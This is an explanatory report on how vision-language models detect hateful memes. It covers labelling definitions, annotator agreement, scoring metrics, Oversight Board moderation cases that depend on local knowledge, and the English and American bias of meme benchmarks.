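# Hateful memes across cultures and the English bias of meme benchmarks

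## What is a hateful meme, and how is a model's ability to recognise one scored?

In research on hate, a meme is an image with a short text laid over it that people copy, alter and pass on online. A hateful meme attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity, caste or gender. Such memes are easy to make, spread quickly and have appeared in connection with violence. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the perpetrators of the 2019 attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, and El Paso, Texas, put memes into their manifestos or posts. Platforms carry far more images than people could inspect, so they rely more and more on software to pick out the hateful ones. Researchers train and test that software on collections of memes that people have labelled, and most of those collections are in English. English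 test scores don't measure how well the software handles a meme that a Bengali, Chinese or Egyptian viewer would find plainly hateful.

Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 public datasets in *MemeLens* and found that the datasets' creators disagreed about what counts as a meme. *MemeLens* kept only images with text, which excluded about 92,000, most of them from a single Twitter collection. Xing and colleagues applied the same rule, though they acknowledged that a picture can convey hate through its symbols alone. Both collections therefore leave out hateful images that have no text.

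Hateful memes are hard for software to recognise because the attack may come only from the combination of caption and image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the best-known English benchmark, illustrates this with the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over a photograph of a skunk. If it is changed to "We love the way Ruritanians smell", referring to the people of a fictional country, the skunk version becomes a hateful meme because it likens a whole nationality to a stinking animal. A program that processes only the caption cannot distinguish this meme from the version with roses, and one that processes only the image has no sign of the attack, since the photograph just shows a skunk.

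Anyone who knows what skunks are like can understand the skunk meme. Coded hate is harder to recognise because it uses a symbol, pun, euphemism or reference that only informed viewers understand. It resembles the dog whistle in politics. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) adopts a definition of a dog whistle as an expression that sends one message to outsiders and a second, often taboo, message to insiders. Suppose that people who dislike Ruritanians have spent a year making jokes about perfume. A picture of a perfume bottle with the words "for the new neighbours" is then an attack to everyone who followed the jokes, and a housewarming present to everyone else. Whoever posted it can always claim to have meant only the innocent message. Once outsiders catch on, insiders have a reason to move to a new code, so a list of known codes goes out of date.

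### Hateful, offensive, harmful

Labellers are given different instructions for different datasets, which matters when comparing results. Kiela and colleagues define hate as a direct or indirect attack on people for their religion, caste, race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, illness or disability. An attack means violent or dehumanising speech, a claim that the group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counts. Abuse of a famous person is not hate unless it targets one of the listed characteristics. Attacking a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organisation, is not hate either, but equating that group with everyone of some ethnicity is. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition almost word for word for an Arabic dataset.

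An offensive meme is rude or insulting but does not target a protected group. The original skunk meme, addressed to "you", is offensive but not hateful. Kiela and colleagues considered sorting memes into hateful, offensive and normal, but rejected the idea because they judged the line between hateful and offensive to be unclear. Rudeness and hate can still occur separately. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from the same English benchmark, separately for uncivil tone and for intolerant content, meaning prejudice, stereotyping or attacks on groups and on pluralism. They found that 13% were rude but not intolerant and 6% were intolerant but civil in tone. The benchmark's own "hateful" label matched their label for intolerance on 89% of memes and their label for rudeness on 80%. A detector that has only learned to spot swearing will therefore get a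 score that overstates its ability to recognise hate, and it will miss hateful memes that are politely worded.

"Harmful" is the widest of the three labels. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) built HarMeme, a dataset of 3,544 memes about COVID-19. They counted a meme as harmful if it could hurt an individual, an organisation, a community or society, including by damaging their reputation. This definition covers all hateful and offensive memes, and many that are neither. One of their examples likens American news organisations, including CNN, to China to suggest that they censor. The comparison may be unfair to CNN, but it isn't hateful because CNN is not a protected group. *Read as You See* (2025) reports that the HarMeme labels lean heavily towards memes that could damage Donald Trump's public image.

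Researchers do not always keep these labels separate. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) follows earlier work in merging HarMeme's "very harmful" and "partially harmful" memes into one class called hateful, so a joke at a politician's expense can be counted as hate speech in the results. The label "hateful" can also mean different things in different datasets. Xing and colleagues include political hostility, including partisan disputes, among their eight kinds of hate, and it accounts for about a quarter of their hateful memes. In the English benchmark, Herrmann and colleagues found 63 memes that expressed political intolerance, of which only 35% were labelled hateful. A detector can therefore score lower on one dataset than on another even if it interprets the memes in both equally well.

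### How a vision-language model classifies a meme

Most recent detectors are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes their three parts. A visual encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, of 16 by 16 pixels for instance, and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model does the same with words or pieces of words, and writes the answer one piece at a time. A fusion mechanism lets the language model use the numbers from the picture while it processes the text. With the skunk meme, the encoder has to pass on that the picture shows a skunk. The language model has to have learned in training that skunks stink and that comparing people with them is an insult.

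To use such a model as a detector, a researcher shows it the meme, often with the caption typed out separately, and asks it to answer with one of two words, such as "hateful" or "neutral". If nobody has typed out the caption, optical character recognition (OCR) software can extract it from the image.

The researcher can prepare the model for this task to different degrees. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the terms that the field still uses:

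- Zero-shot: the model gets an instruction and no labelled example.
- One-shot: the instruction comes with a single labelled example (some meme studies give one per label).
- Few-shot: the instruction comes with several. The GPT-3 paper typically used 10 to 100; with memes, where every example includes a picture, three or five is more usual.
- Fine-tuning: the researcher trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands of them, and this changes the model's internal weights. The other three methods leave the weights alone.

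Fine-tuning tends to give the best scores on the dataset the model was tuned on. But it needs a new labelled dataset for every task, and the model may learn accidental patterns that hold only in that dataset. A zero-shot test avoids this but is somewhat ambiguous. If the prompt only asks whether a meme is hateful, the model has to rely on the notion of hate it learned in earlier training, which may differ from the one used by the people who labelled the test set.

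### Where the labels come from

Researchers usually write guidelines, train a small team of annotators to apply them, have several members judge each meme independently, and take the majority verdict. Pramanick and colleagues employed 15 annotators in groups of three, and called in a fourth person when a group did not agree well enough.

How far annotators agree is a first check on whether the labels mean anything, and the obvious measure, the percentage of memes on which two people give the same answer, flatters them. Suppose that two annotators each call 10% of memes hateful, entirely at random. They will still agree on 82% of memes, nearly always because both said "not hateful". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets it out, with Pₒ for the observed share of agreement and Pₑ for the share to expect by chance,

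κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 90% of memes and each calls 10% hateful, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each called half of the memes hateful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for memes that some annotators skipped.

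Correcting for chance can lower agreement scores considerably. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, two experts agreed on 90% of memes about intolerance, for a kappa of 0.78. One of those experts and a trained non-expert agreed on 67%, but their kappa was only 0.37. Training helps a good deal. In the HarMeme project, average kappa rose from about 0.30 in a trial on 200 memes to about 0.70 in the final round.

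These numbers matter more than the adjectives that papers attach to them. James notes that no scale of "moderate" and "substantial" agreement is universally accepted. Kiela and colleagues call a kappa of 0.68 moderate, while Kmainasi and colleagues describe a range that starts at 0.67 as substantial to near-perfect. Kappa also measures only how consistently annotators label, so a high score doesn't mean the labels are correct. Three annotators who have never heard of the perfume joke will all mark the perfume meme as harmless, and a model that correctly flags it will be scored as wrong.

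### Scoring a detector

Take 1,000 memes, of which annotators have labelled 340 hateful. A model flags 40 memes, and 34 of those are hateful.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 34 | 306 | 340 |
| Not hateful | 6 | 654 | 660 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all memes that the model gets right, 34 plus 654 out of 1,000, or 68.8%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, 34 out of 40, or 85%. Recall on hateful memes is the share of them that the model flags, 34 out of 340, or 10%.

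So a detector with respectable accuracy and excellent precision misses nine in ten hateful memes. Its accuracy comes almost entirely from not flagging harmless memes, and a program that never flagged anything would be 66% accurate.

Macro-F1 is less misleading than accuracy when one class is rare. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.18 for the hateful class and 0.81 for the "not hateful" class, where precision is 68% and recall is 99%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.49, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that never flags anything gets 0.40, so 0.49 is a poor score regardless of the model's accuracy.

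These numbers are close to real ones. Kmainasi and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model from Microsoft, zero-shot on the 1,000 test memes of the Arabic dataset. They measured an accuracy of 68.2%, a macro-F1 of 0.486 and a recall of 9.5%.

Accuracy also depends on how common each class is, a defect that *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out. The detector from the table catches 10% of hateful memes and wrongly flags about 1% of the others. If those rates stay the same, its accuracy is about 55% on a test set that is half hateful and about 95% on a feed where one meme in twenty is hateful. Recall is 10% in both cases, but precision falls to about 37% on the feed, so most of the flags there would be mistakes. Because F1 includes precision, macro-F1 also changes with the mix, and comparing it across datasets with different shares of hateful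 memes takes some care.

Opitz points out that some papers use the name "macro-F1" for a different formula, which averages precision and recall separately over the classes and then combines the two averages. On the table above, that formula gives 0.64, while the usual one gives 0.49.

Similar accuracy scores can also hide large differences in the errors models make. Herrmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a commercial OpenAI model, zero-shot, and fine-tuned the smaller open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benchmark's hateful label. Accuracy was 80% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Qwen, but GPT-5.1 missed 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 22% of the others, while Qwen missed 58% and wrongly flagged 4%. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the fine-tuned model missed three in four hateful memes.

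## What local knowledge can a hateful meme depend on?

Real memes work the same way as the fictional perfume meme. Some of the best documented have come before the Oversight Board, an independent panel that rules on whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was right to remove a post or leave it up. For each case, the Board publishes a description of the post, an explanation of its references, often with help from linguists and regional experts, and an account of how Meta's reviewers and automated systems handled it. The Board picks difficult or important cases, so its decisions can show how moderation fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

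### New year in Cologne

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) asked people in five countries whether the same memes were hate speech. One meme was captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", which to most people sounds like holiday plans. Most respondents in Germany judged it to be hate speech, while most in the United States, Mexico, India and China judged that it was not.

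Germans are likely to remember New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne. The city recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints for that night, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a national row over refugee policy followed. To anyone who remembers this, "new year in Cologne" means the assaults, and somebody who arrives "just in time" for them is coming to take part. Because the row was about refugees, the joke reads as a claim that refugees come to Germany to assault women, a meaning the same caption would not have had in December 2014.

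Translation probably didn't cause the disagreement, since annotators saw the caption in their own language and two native speakers had checked each translation. A translation can't supply knowledge of the assaults, but the votes don't prove that ignorance of them caused the disagreement. Annotators could answer only "hate speech", "non-hate speech" or "I don't know", so a Mexican who had never heard of the assaults would have given the same answer as one who had but found the joke acceptable.

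### The piper of Knin

In December 2021 a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted a two-minute video made from Disney's cartoon of the Pied Piper. The video works like a captioned-image meme because it puts new labels on a familiar picture. An outsider sees a town overrun by rats, a piper who lures them away, and townspeople who live happily ever after. Neither the video nor its caption mentions Serbs. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision of June 2022 explains why Croatian viewers nevertheless knew that the rats stood for Serbs.

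| In the video | What a Croatian viewer is likely to know |
|---|---|
| The town is called Knin instead of Hamelin | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia during the war of 1991–1995. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, in Operation Storm. |
| The piper comes from the village of Čavoglave | The singer of Thompson, a Croatian band, comes from there. The band became known during the war for an anti-Serb song with the village's name in its title. |
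| The rats sing their "favourite song" | The song commemorates Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serbian fighters in the Second World War. |
| The piper herds the rats into a tractor, which disappears | Some Serbs fled on tractors in 1995, and people now mention tractors to humiliate or threaten Serbs. |

A viewer who knows this can see that the rats are the Serbs of Knin and that the happy ending celebrates their expulsion. The tractor is the most important detail. In the fairy tale the rats follow a tune and nobody forces them to leave, but the tractor refers to a real military operation that reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Meta thought the video would need a more overt link to the violence to count as a threat, while the Board thought the tractor was that link.

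Users reported the video 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Meta's reviewers assessed it about 40 times, found no violation each time, and never passed it on to the company's specialist teams. Once enough reviewers had cleared a post, an automated system closed further reports without anyone looking at them. The video reached more than 380,000 views. Meta decided that the video broke the spirit of its hate speech rules only after the Board took up the case, and later decided that it also broke the rules as written.

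The reviewers probably understood the references. All of them spoke Croatian, and the comments under the video show that ordinary users understood it. The Board inferred that the reviewers had read the rules as covering only explicit comparisons between Serbs and rats. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and not to consider intent. The decision quotes no reviewer, so some may have missed an allusion, but that is unlikely to explain some 40 identical verdicts. A reviewer can understand a hateful meme and still leave it up if they think the rules cover only what it states outright, and a VLM could fail in the same way if its prompt defined hate too narrowly.

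### Curtains in Poland

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain with blue, pink and white stripes. The Polish text described a new technology, "curtains that hang themselves", with the words "spring cleaning" and a heart above it. Someone who doesn't recognise the references sees a weak joke about a household gadget.

The stripes are from the transgender flag. Linguists the Board consulted for its January 2024 decision, *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, explained that the text plays on hanging curtains and hanging oneself, and that "spring cleaning" can also mean getting rid of unwanted things or people. Trans people have a raised risk of suicide, so the three parts together express approval of their deaths, and the heart makes that approval plain.

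The flag is international and the pun works just as well in English, so an outsider would most need a Polish speaker to explain the second meaning of "spring cleaning". The Board also considered the hostility toward trans people in Polish public life, including statements by senior politicians, when it judged what harm the post could do.

Eleven users reported the post, one of them twice. Meta's automated systems closed ten of the twelve reports, including every report for hate speech. The first hate speech report got low scores for severity and for how widely the post was spreading, and the system treated the later ones as duplicates. Human reviewers assessed the other two reports, made under the rules on suicide and self-injury, and found no violation. Another reviewer rejected an appeal. The user's profile contained the sentence "I am a transphobe", which broke Meta's rules by itself,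 but Meta considered it only after the Board selected the case.

Meta defended its reviewers, saying they had applied its guidelines strictly. Its rules protect people, not ideas, and it would normally treat an attack on a flag as an attack on an idea. Meta changed its mind because it concluded that the text had to be about people, since only people can hang themselves. The Board asked Meta to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people even if the picture shows no human figure.

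The experts found no sign that curtains were an established code for trans people, so even an up-to-date list of known codes would not have included them. The viewer had to work out a new insult from a flag, a pun and an everyday phrase. The perfume meme, by contrast, depends on a year of earlier jokes.

### Symbols with several meanings

A symbol can also have two established meanings, one of them innocent. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used the swastika for thousands of years as a sign of divinity and good fortune. For Jains, its four arms stand for the four states in which a being can be reborn. The official emblem of the Indian state of Bihar includes two swastikas. The swastika was also a lucky charm in the West in the early 20th century, and the American pilot Matilde Moisant wore one on her uniform in 1912. Then the Nazi party adopted it and put it on Germany's national flag. Most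 people in the West now associate it with Nazism, and Germany and several other countries restrict its display.

A photograph of a swastika on a front door, captioned "Welcome to the neighbourhood", is a blessing if the door belongs to a Hindu family in Ahmedabad during a festival, and a threat if it belongs to a Jewish family in Berlin. A viewer can't tell which from the shape alone, because the religious swastika can face either way, or from the country alone, because there are Hindu homes in Berlin too. The viewer needs to know both traditions and look for signs of which one the picture belongs to.

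The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes three lists that Meta keeps of such symbols. The first is very short and contains notorious emblems of banned groups, which reviewers treat as violations in themselves. The second is much longer and covers symbols that appear mostly in hateful contexts. Reviewers normally remove these too, unless the post is, for example, a political discussion of the symbol. The third is also very short and contains symbols with common innocent uses, so Meta leaves them to specialists, who look at the context.

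The Odal rune, which is on the third list, is a letter from an alphabet that Europeans used before the Latin one. The Nazis appropriated the rune. Two of the three Instagram posts in the decision contained it, and Meta and the Board agreed to remove one and keep the other. The removed post showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt with an assault rifle and the white supremacist slogan "Defend Europe". Its caption put the rune among hearts, a flexed arm and a rifle made of typed symbols. The Board accepted that each of these signs alone might not break the rules, but found that together they glorified white supremacy. The other post showed drawings of the rune wound around a sword, with a line about fate and blood from Ernst Jünger, a German nationalist writer who criticised the Nazis. Its caption offered prints for sale and gave a short history of the rune that left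 out the Nazis. The Board did not think the sword, the only sign of violence, was enough to justify removing the post.

The remaining post showed a masked woman with the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. The caption expressed pride in being Slavic and the hope that the user's people would "wake up". Most Board members thought the post glorified white nationalism. A minority disagreed, because Slavic pride can have cultural and historical meanings unrelated to white nationalism. Everyone on the Board knew what a kolovrat was, so they disagreed because of differences in judgement rather than knowledge.

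Any such list also reflects what its makers know. Meta told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of the first or third list. The Board asked Meta to check that the lists cover hateful ideologies outside Europe and North America. It also worried that Meta was removing innocent posts without collecting detailed enough data to show this. Of the 100 public comments on the case, 95 came from the United States and Canada. In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta promised to assess whether regular audits were feasible. It also described an existing safeguard. Meta compares new uploads with stored images that break its rules, and a system raises an alert when a stored image starts to match many harmless posts.

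### Kinds of local knowledge

The cases point to five kinds of knowledge, and a single meme may require several of them.

- Symbol: what a flag, rune, animal or object stands for, and which of its meanings fits the context.
- Script and wordplay: puns, double meanings and the look of the writing.
- Event: something that happened, and what people now imply by mentioning it.
- Political figure: who a person is, and what they have recently done or stood for.
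- Stereotype: what people in a given place commonly allege about a group.

Wordplay is particularly hard to study across languages. In Chinese, for example, many characters share a sound, so a writer can replace one character with another that sounds the same. Bui and colleagues removed captions with wordplay from their collection because translation could distort them, so their results can't show how much trouble puns cause. The look of the writing can matter too. The "Defend Europe" T-shirt used Fraktur, an old German typeface that people sometimes associate with the Nazis. A researcher who types out the caption for a model, or extracts it with OCR, loses the typeface.

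A Hindi meme shows why it matters to recognise a politician. It pictured a sheathed sword, with text saying that the sword should leave its sheath if an unbeliever spoke against the Prophet. The hashtags called the French president Emmanuel Macron the devil and urged a boycott of French products. Facebook referred the case to the Oversight Board because it saw a tension between religious speech and a possible threat. In the autumn of 2020 Macron had defended the right to publish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. A viewer who knows this can focus on whether the meme is an angry protest against one politician or a veiled call to violence, while others may take it for a threat against unbelievers in general. The interpretation also affects the label, since most definitions of hate cover attacks on religious groups but not on a president for his politics.

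A Brazilian video shows how recognising a stereotype can depend on local knowledge. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) describes it as a film scene in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. The added text names the characters after European football clubs and mentions boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption is a single monkey emoji. Many people around the world would recognise the racist comparison once they knew that the monkey stood for a person, but to work that out they need to know that European clubs compete to sign young Brazilian players, many of whom are Black. Meta left the video up, but the Oversight Board (2026) overturned that decision and called for Meta to train its automated systems on current data suited to the region.

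A hateful meme can depend on a stereotype that exists in one country but not in another. Bui and colleagues asked people with ties to both India and the United States why annotators in the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. One replied that a meme relied on a stereotype of Asians that is offensive in the United States and doesn't exist in India.

### When missing knowledge causes a false alarm

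Someone without local knowledge can miss an attack, but can also mistake a harmless post for one. Before elections in Turkey, Meta removed posts by three Turkish media organisations because they contained a video in which one politician called another a "servant of the British". Taken literally, the phrase looks like an insult about nationality, but in Turkish politics it accuses an opponent of serving foreign interests. The Oversight Board found that it was not hate speech and that the removals had made it harder for the organisations to report the news.

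In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man has to choose between two red buttons, with a Turkish flag in place of the man's face. One button said that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it. Someone who reads only the words will see a denial of the genocide next to a justification of it. One reviewer classed the post as hate speech, another as cruelty towards victims, and Facebook removed it.

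Two further pieces of knowledge reverse the meme's meaning. People use the two-buttons cartoon to mock somebody who holds two contradictory positions, and the Turkish government denies that the killings of Armenians from 1915 onwards were genocide. In the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision, the majority concluded that the user was ridiculing the government for denying the atrocities while justifying them. Facebook had removed the post to protect Armenians, although the post supported them. People who spend time with memes know the cartoon's format whatever country they live in, but a historian of the Ottoman Empire might well not.

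Facebook had argued that the sweating figure could as easily be embracing the two statements as condemning them. A minority of the Board also found the user's intent too unclear. The majority's reading is more convincing, because if the figure agreed with both statements, it would have no reason to sweat.

A detector that lacks local knowledge loses recall when it lets the Knin cartoon through and precision when it flags the two-buttons meme. Making the detector flag more readily would improve only recall. If it flagged every picture that combined a national flag with talk of killing, it would catch more hate but also remove more satire. The Board recommended instead that Facebook put its reviewers in touch with its local teams and give reviewers enough time to consult them.

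## In what ways are the standard meme benchmarks English?

A model can learn little about what a tractor can mean in Croatia, or "spring cleaning" in Polish, from the datasets that researchers use to train and test meme detectors. Most of the memes in these datasets are in English, but the bias goes beyond language. The best-known benchmark comes from American social media groups, several others deal with American politics, and the most influential definition of hate resembles an American company's rules. Some of the datasets in other languages consist of translated English memes.

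### Memes per language

Shahroor and colleagues list 38 public datasets in nine languages in *MemeLens*, but these come from only 15 collections, because they list a collection once for each task. MAMI, an English collection about misogyny, appears five times, once each for its misogyny, shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence labels. English accounts for 20 of the 38 entries and 75% of the labelled items (180,092 of 240,395).

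Counting each collection once per language gives a better idea of how many different memes there are. The last column includes only memes that annotators labelled as hateful or not hateful, rather than, for example, sarcastic or misogynous.

| Language | Entries | Different memes (approx.) | With a hate label (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 100,300 | 71,300 |
| Arabic | 2 | 8,200 | 3,100 |
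| Bengali | 4 | 8,200 | 4,200 |
| Russian | 1 | 6,500 | 0 |
| Chinese | 4 | 6,100 | 300 |
| Hindi-English (code-mixed) | 2 | 4,900 | 0 |
| Romanian | 2 | 500 | 0 |
| German | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Hindi | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Spanish | 1 | 300 | 300 |

English accounts for 74% of the memes and 89% of those with a hate label. Much of this is due to MMHS150K, a collection of Twitter posts that contributes about 59,000 items even after Shahroor and colleagues removed the pictures without text. Without it, the shares would be 54% and 59%. The Arabic figure may be too high, because one of the two Arabic collections adds hate labels to memes from an earlier collection on propaganda.

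The *MemeLens* inventory has no entry for French, Portuguese, Japanese, Indonesian, Urdu, Turkish, Swahili, Croatian or Polish. Datasets in those languages may still exist, because the inventory is incomplete. It omits an Italian collection of 1,000 memes and a Mexican Spanish one of 2,263, both used in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Kmainasi and colleagues published their 5,000 Arabic memes half a year after the inventory came out. Together, these three collections are still smaller than MAMI.

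### How Facebook built the Hateful Memes Challenge

Herrmann and colleagues call the Hateful Memes Challenge the most widely used benchmark of its kind. To create it, Kiela and colleagues at Facebook started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes with non-English text, nudity, calls to violence or similar material. The team also removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows, and the benchmark was supposed to test whether models could combine picture and caption. About 46,000 memes remained.

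The team did not want to publish pictures by unknown creators, so it rebuilt the memes. For each one, annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that would preserve the meaning, and laid the original caption over it. If they found none, they discarded the meme.

This step probably removed many local references. A stock photograph of a skunk can replace any other photograph of a skunk, but it's hard to think of one that could replace the two-buttons cartoon, which works only if people recognise the drawing. Kiela and colleagues don't say how many memes they lost this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

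The annotators worked for an outside company and had four hours of training on the definition of hate, followed by three trial rounds with feedback. Several of them rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, unsure or definitely not hateful, and experts settled serious disagreements. All this work took an average of 27 minutes per meme in the final dataset. The paper doesn't report which country the annotators lived in, although the votes on the Cologne meme suggest that an annotator's country can change the label.

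For the hateful memes, annotators then tried to make "benign confounders", which are copies made harmless by the smallest possible change to the picture or the caption. For the Ruritanian skunk meme, one confounder would keep the caption and replace the skunk with roses. Another would keep the skunk and change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell".

Confounders penalise shortcuts, because a model that processes only captions or only pictures can't distinguish the two memes in some of these pairs, so it misclassifies one meme in each. Without confounders, a model might do quite well by flagging every caption that contains "black" or "white", words that are common in the hateful memes.

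Half of the test set is hateful. In most of the hateful memes, the hate comes from the combination of picture and caption, but in a fifth it comes from the picture or the caption alone. Of the harmless half, four in five are benign confounders and the rest are random memes.

This design is good at testing whether a model combines picture and caption, but it tests local knowledge much less. Some of the memes require knowledge of the world, for instance of the Holocaust or of terrorist groups, but a model could classify every skunk and rose meme correctly without knowing what happened in Knin.

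### From 69.5% to 83.5%

In 2020, a separate group of trained annotators matched the final labels on 84.7% of the test memes. The best of the models that Kiela and colleagues tried, an early vision-language model called VisualBERT, scored 69.5%. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model that used only captions scored 62.8%. Facebook ran a public competition with 3,173 participants. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) describes the entry that came third, with an accuracy of 76.5%. The organisers ranked entries on a new set of memes, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

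By September 2026, a model had almost matched the human score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, reached 83.5% by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that scored 63.4% zero-shot. They first had AI agents look up each training meme's references on Wikipedia and write notes on what the caption, the picture and the two together conveyed. They trained the model to write these notes before training it to classify memes. Finally, they trained it further on the memes where its predictions were least certain.

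Ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.6%, and adding the notes before fine-tuning raised the score to 81.9%. So background knowledge seems to help even with American memes. The notes may also have helped in other ways, because the agents that wrote them knew the correct label and explained how picture and caption worked together. With the last step included, the notes added only about three points (from 80.4% to 83.5%).

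The fine-tuned model that scored 83.5% had trained on thousands of labelled memes from the same collection, while the human figure measures how often non-experts without that practice agreed with the labels. The two scores therefore don't show that models understand hateful memes nearly as well as people do. Current AI may also be able to score higher than 83.5%, since Xu and colleagues left out commercial models, whose safety filters may block answers about very harmful memes. In *PEST* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 with a few examples in the prompt.

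### Whom and what the English memes are about

Kiela and colleagues checked which groups the hateful memes in their validation set attacked. Of these memes, 47% attacked people by race or ethnicity and 39% by religion, followed by gender (15%), nationality (10%) and disability or disease (8%). A meme could attack several groups. The benchmark's definition of hate includes caste, but caste is not among the nine categories the team identified in the memes.

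The vocabulary is also recognisably American. "Muslims", "black", "white" and "america" are among the most frequent words in memes whose text alone is hateful, and "trump" is among the most frequent in the random harmless ones. "Dishwasher" is also frequent, because many memes use it as a name for women. A model that learns this usage is learning mostly about misogyny in English.

Other English collections cover narrower subjects. The figures below for MAMI and MMHS150K come from Shahroor and colleagues, and the rest come from Sharma and Patil's *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026).

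| Collection | Memes | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 3,544 | COVID-19 |
| Harm-P | 3,552 | US politics |
| MultiOFF | 743 | A US election |
| CrisisHateMM | 4,723 | The war between Russia and Ukraine |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | The LGBTQ+ movement |
| MAMI | 11,000 | Misogyny |
| MMHS150K | about 59,000 with text in the image | Hate speech on Twitter |

Harm-C is the HarMeme dataset, whose labels lean heavily towards memes that could damage Donald Trump's image. A model trained on Harm-C, Harm-P and MultiOFF learns a lot about American politicians and disputes from a few particular years. None of the dozen earlier collections that Sharma and Patil compare has the politics of Britain, Nigeria or any other English-speaking country outside the United States as its stated subject. So British or Nigerian users may not benefit much from the abundance of English data either.

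The subjects of MAMI and PrideMM are less tied to one country, since people everywhere make hateful jokes about women and gay people. Some of what a model learns from these memes, such as how they treat women as objects, should carry over to other places. To understand the Polish curtain post, though, a model trained on PrideMM would still need to know the second meaning of "spring cleaning", even if it might well recognise the colours of the transgender flag.

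### What the label leaves out

The relabelling by Herrmann and colleagues also shows which kinds of hostility the benchmark's "hateful" label covers. They drew their 2,030 memes at random from each part of the benchmark. Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled them, discussed their interpretations, and reviewed the memes the experts had disagreed on.

The benchmark labels 92% of the memes they considered racist as hateful, along with 92% of those showing intolerance based on gender and 91% of those showing religious intolerance. The figure is only 35% for political intolerance, which means denying the legitimacy of opposing views or calling for the elimination of political actors. That is no higher than the share of hateful memes in the whole sample, so knowing that a meme is politically intolerant doesn't help predict its label. Such memes were few, but the difference from the other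 kinds is far too large to be chance.

The result follows from the definition, which doesn't list political opinion among the protected characteristics. Kiela and colleagues note that their definition resembles the hate speech rules of companies such as Facebook. Herrmann and colleagues think a platform could reasonably concentrate on attacks on identity. But they object that the benchmark's documentation never states this priority, so people who train a detector on it may adopt the priority without noticing.

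When researchers elsewhere borrow the definition, as Kmainasi and colleagues did for Arabic memes, they also adopt its exclusion of political hostility, though that exclusion is not particularly English. The Russian collection in *MemeLens* contains memes from Russian Telegram channels, labelled according to Facebook's Community Standards. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but in a country where the worst hostility is between political camps, a detector can score well on such labels and still miss much of what local people worry about.

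More detailed labels seem to improve accuracy even on the benchmark's own hateful label. When Herrmann and colleagues added their labels for incivility and intolerance to the training data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the hateful label rose from 77% to 82%, slightly above GPT-5.1's zero-shot accuracy. When Qwen was trained and tested on intolerance instead, it missed 36% of intolerant memes, compared with 58% of hateful memes under the hateful label, but it wrongly flagged more of the other memes (9%).

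### Translated memes and native memes

A native meme is one that people made and shared within the culture under study. A translated meme has a caption in the local language but started elsewhere, usually on the English-speaking internet. In the inventory above, every German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese meme with a hate label comes from Multi3Hate, the collection that includes the Cologne meme. Multi3Hate has the same 300 memes in each language, and Wang and colleagues point out that the content comes from English sources. Besides English, then, only Arabic and Bengali have native memes with a hate label in *MemeLens*.

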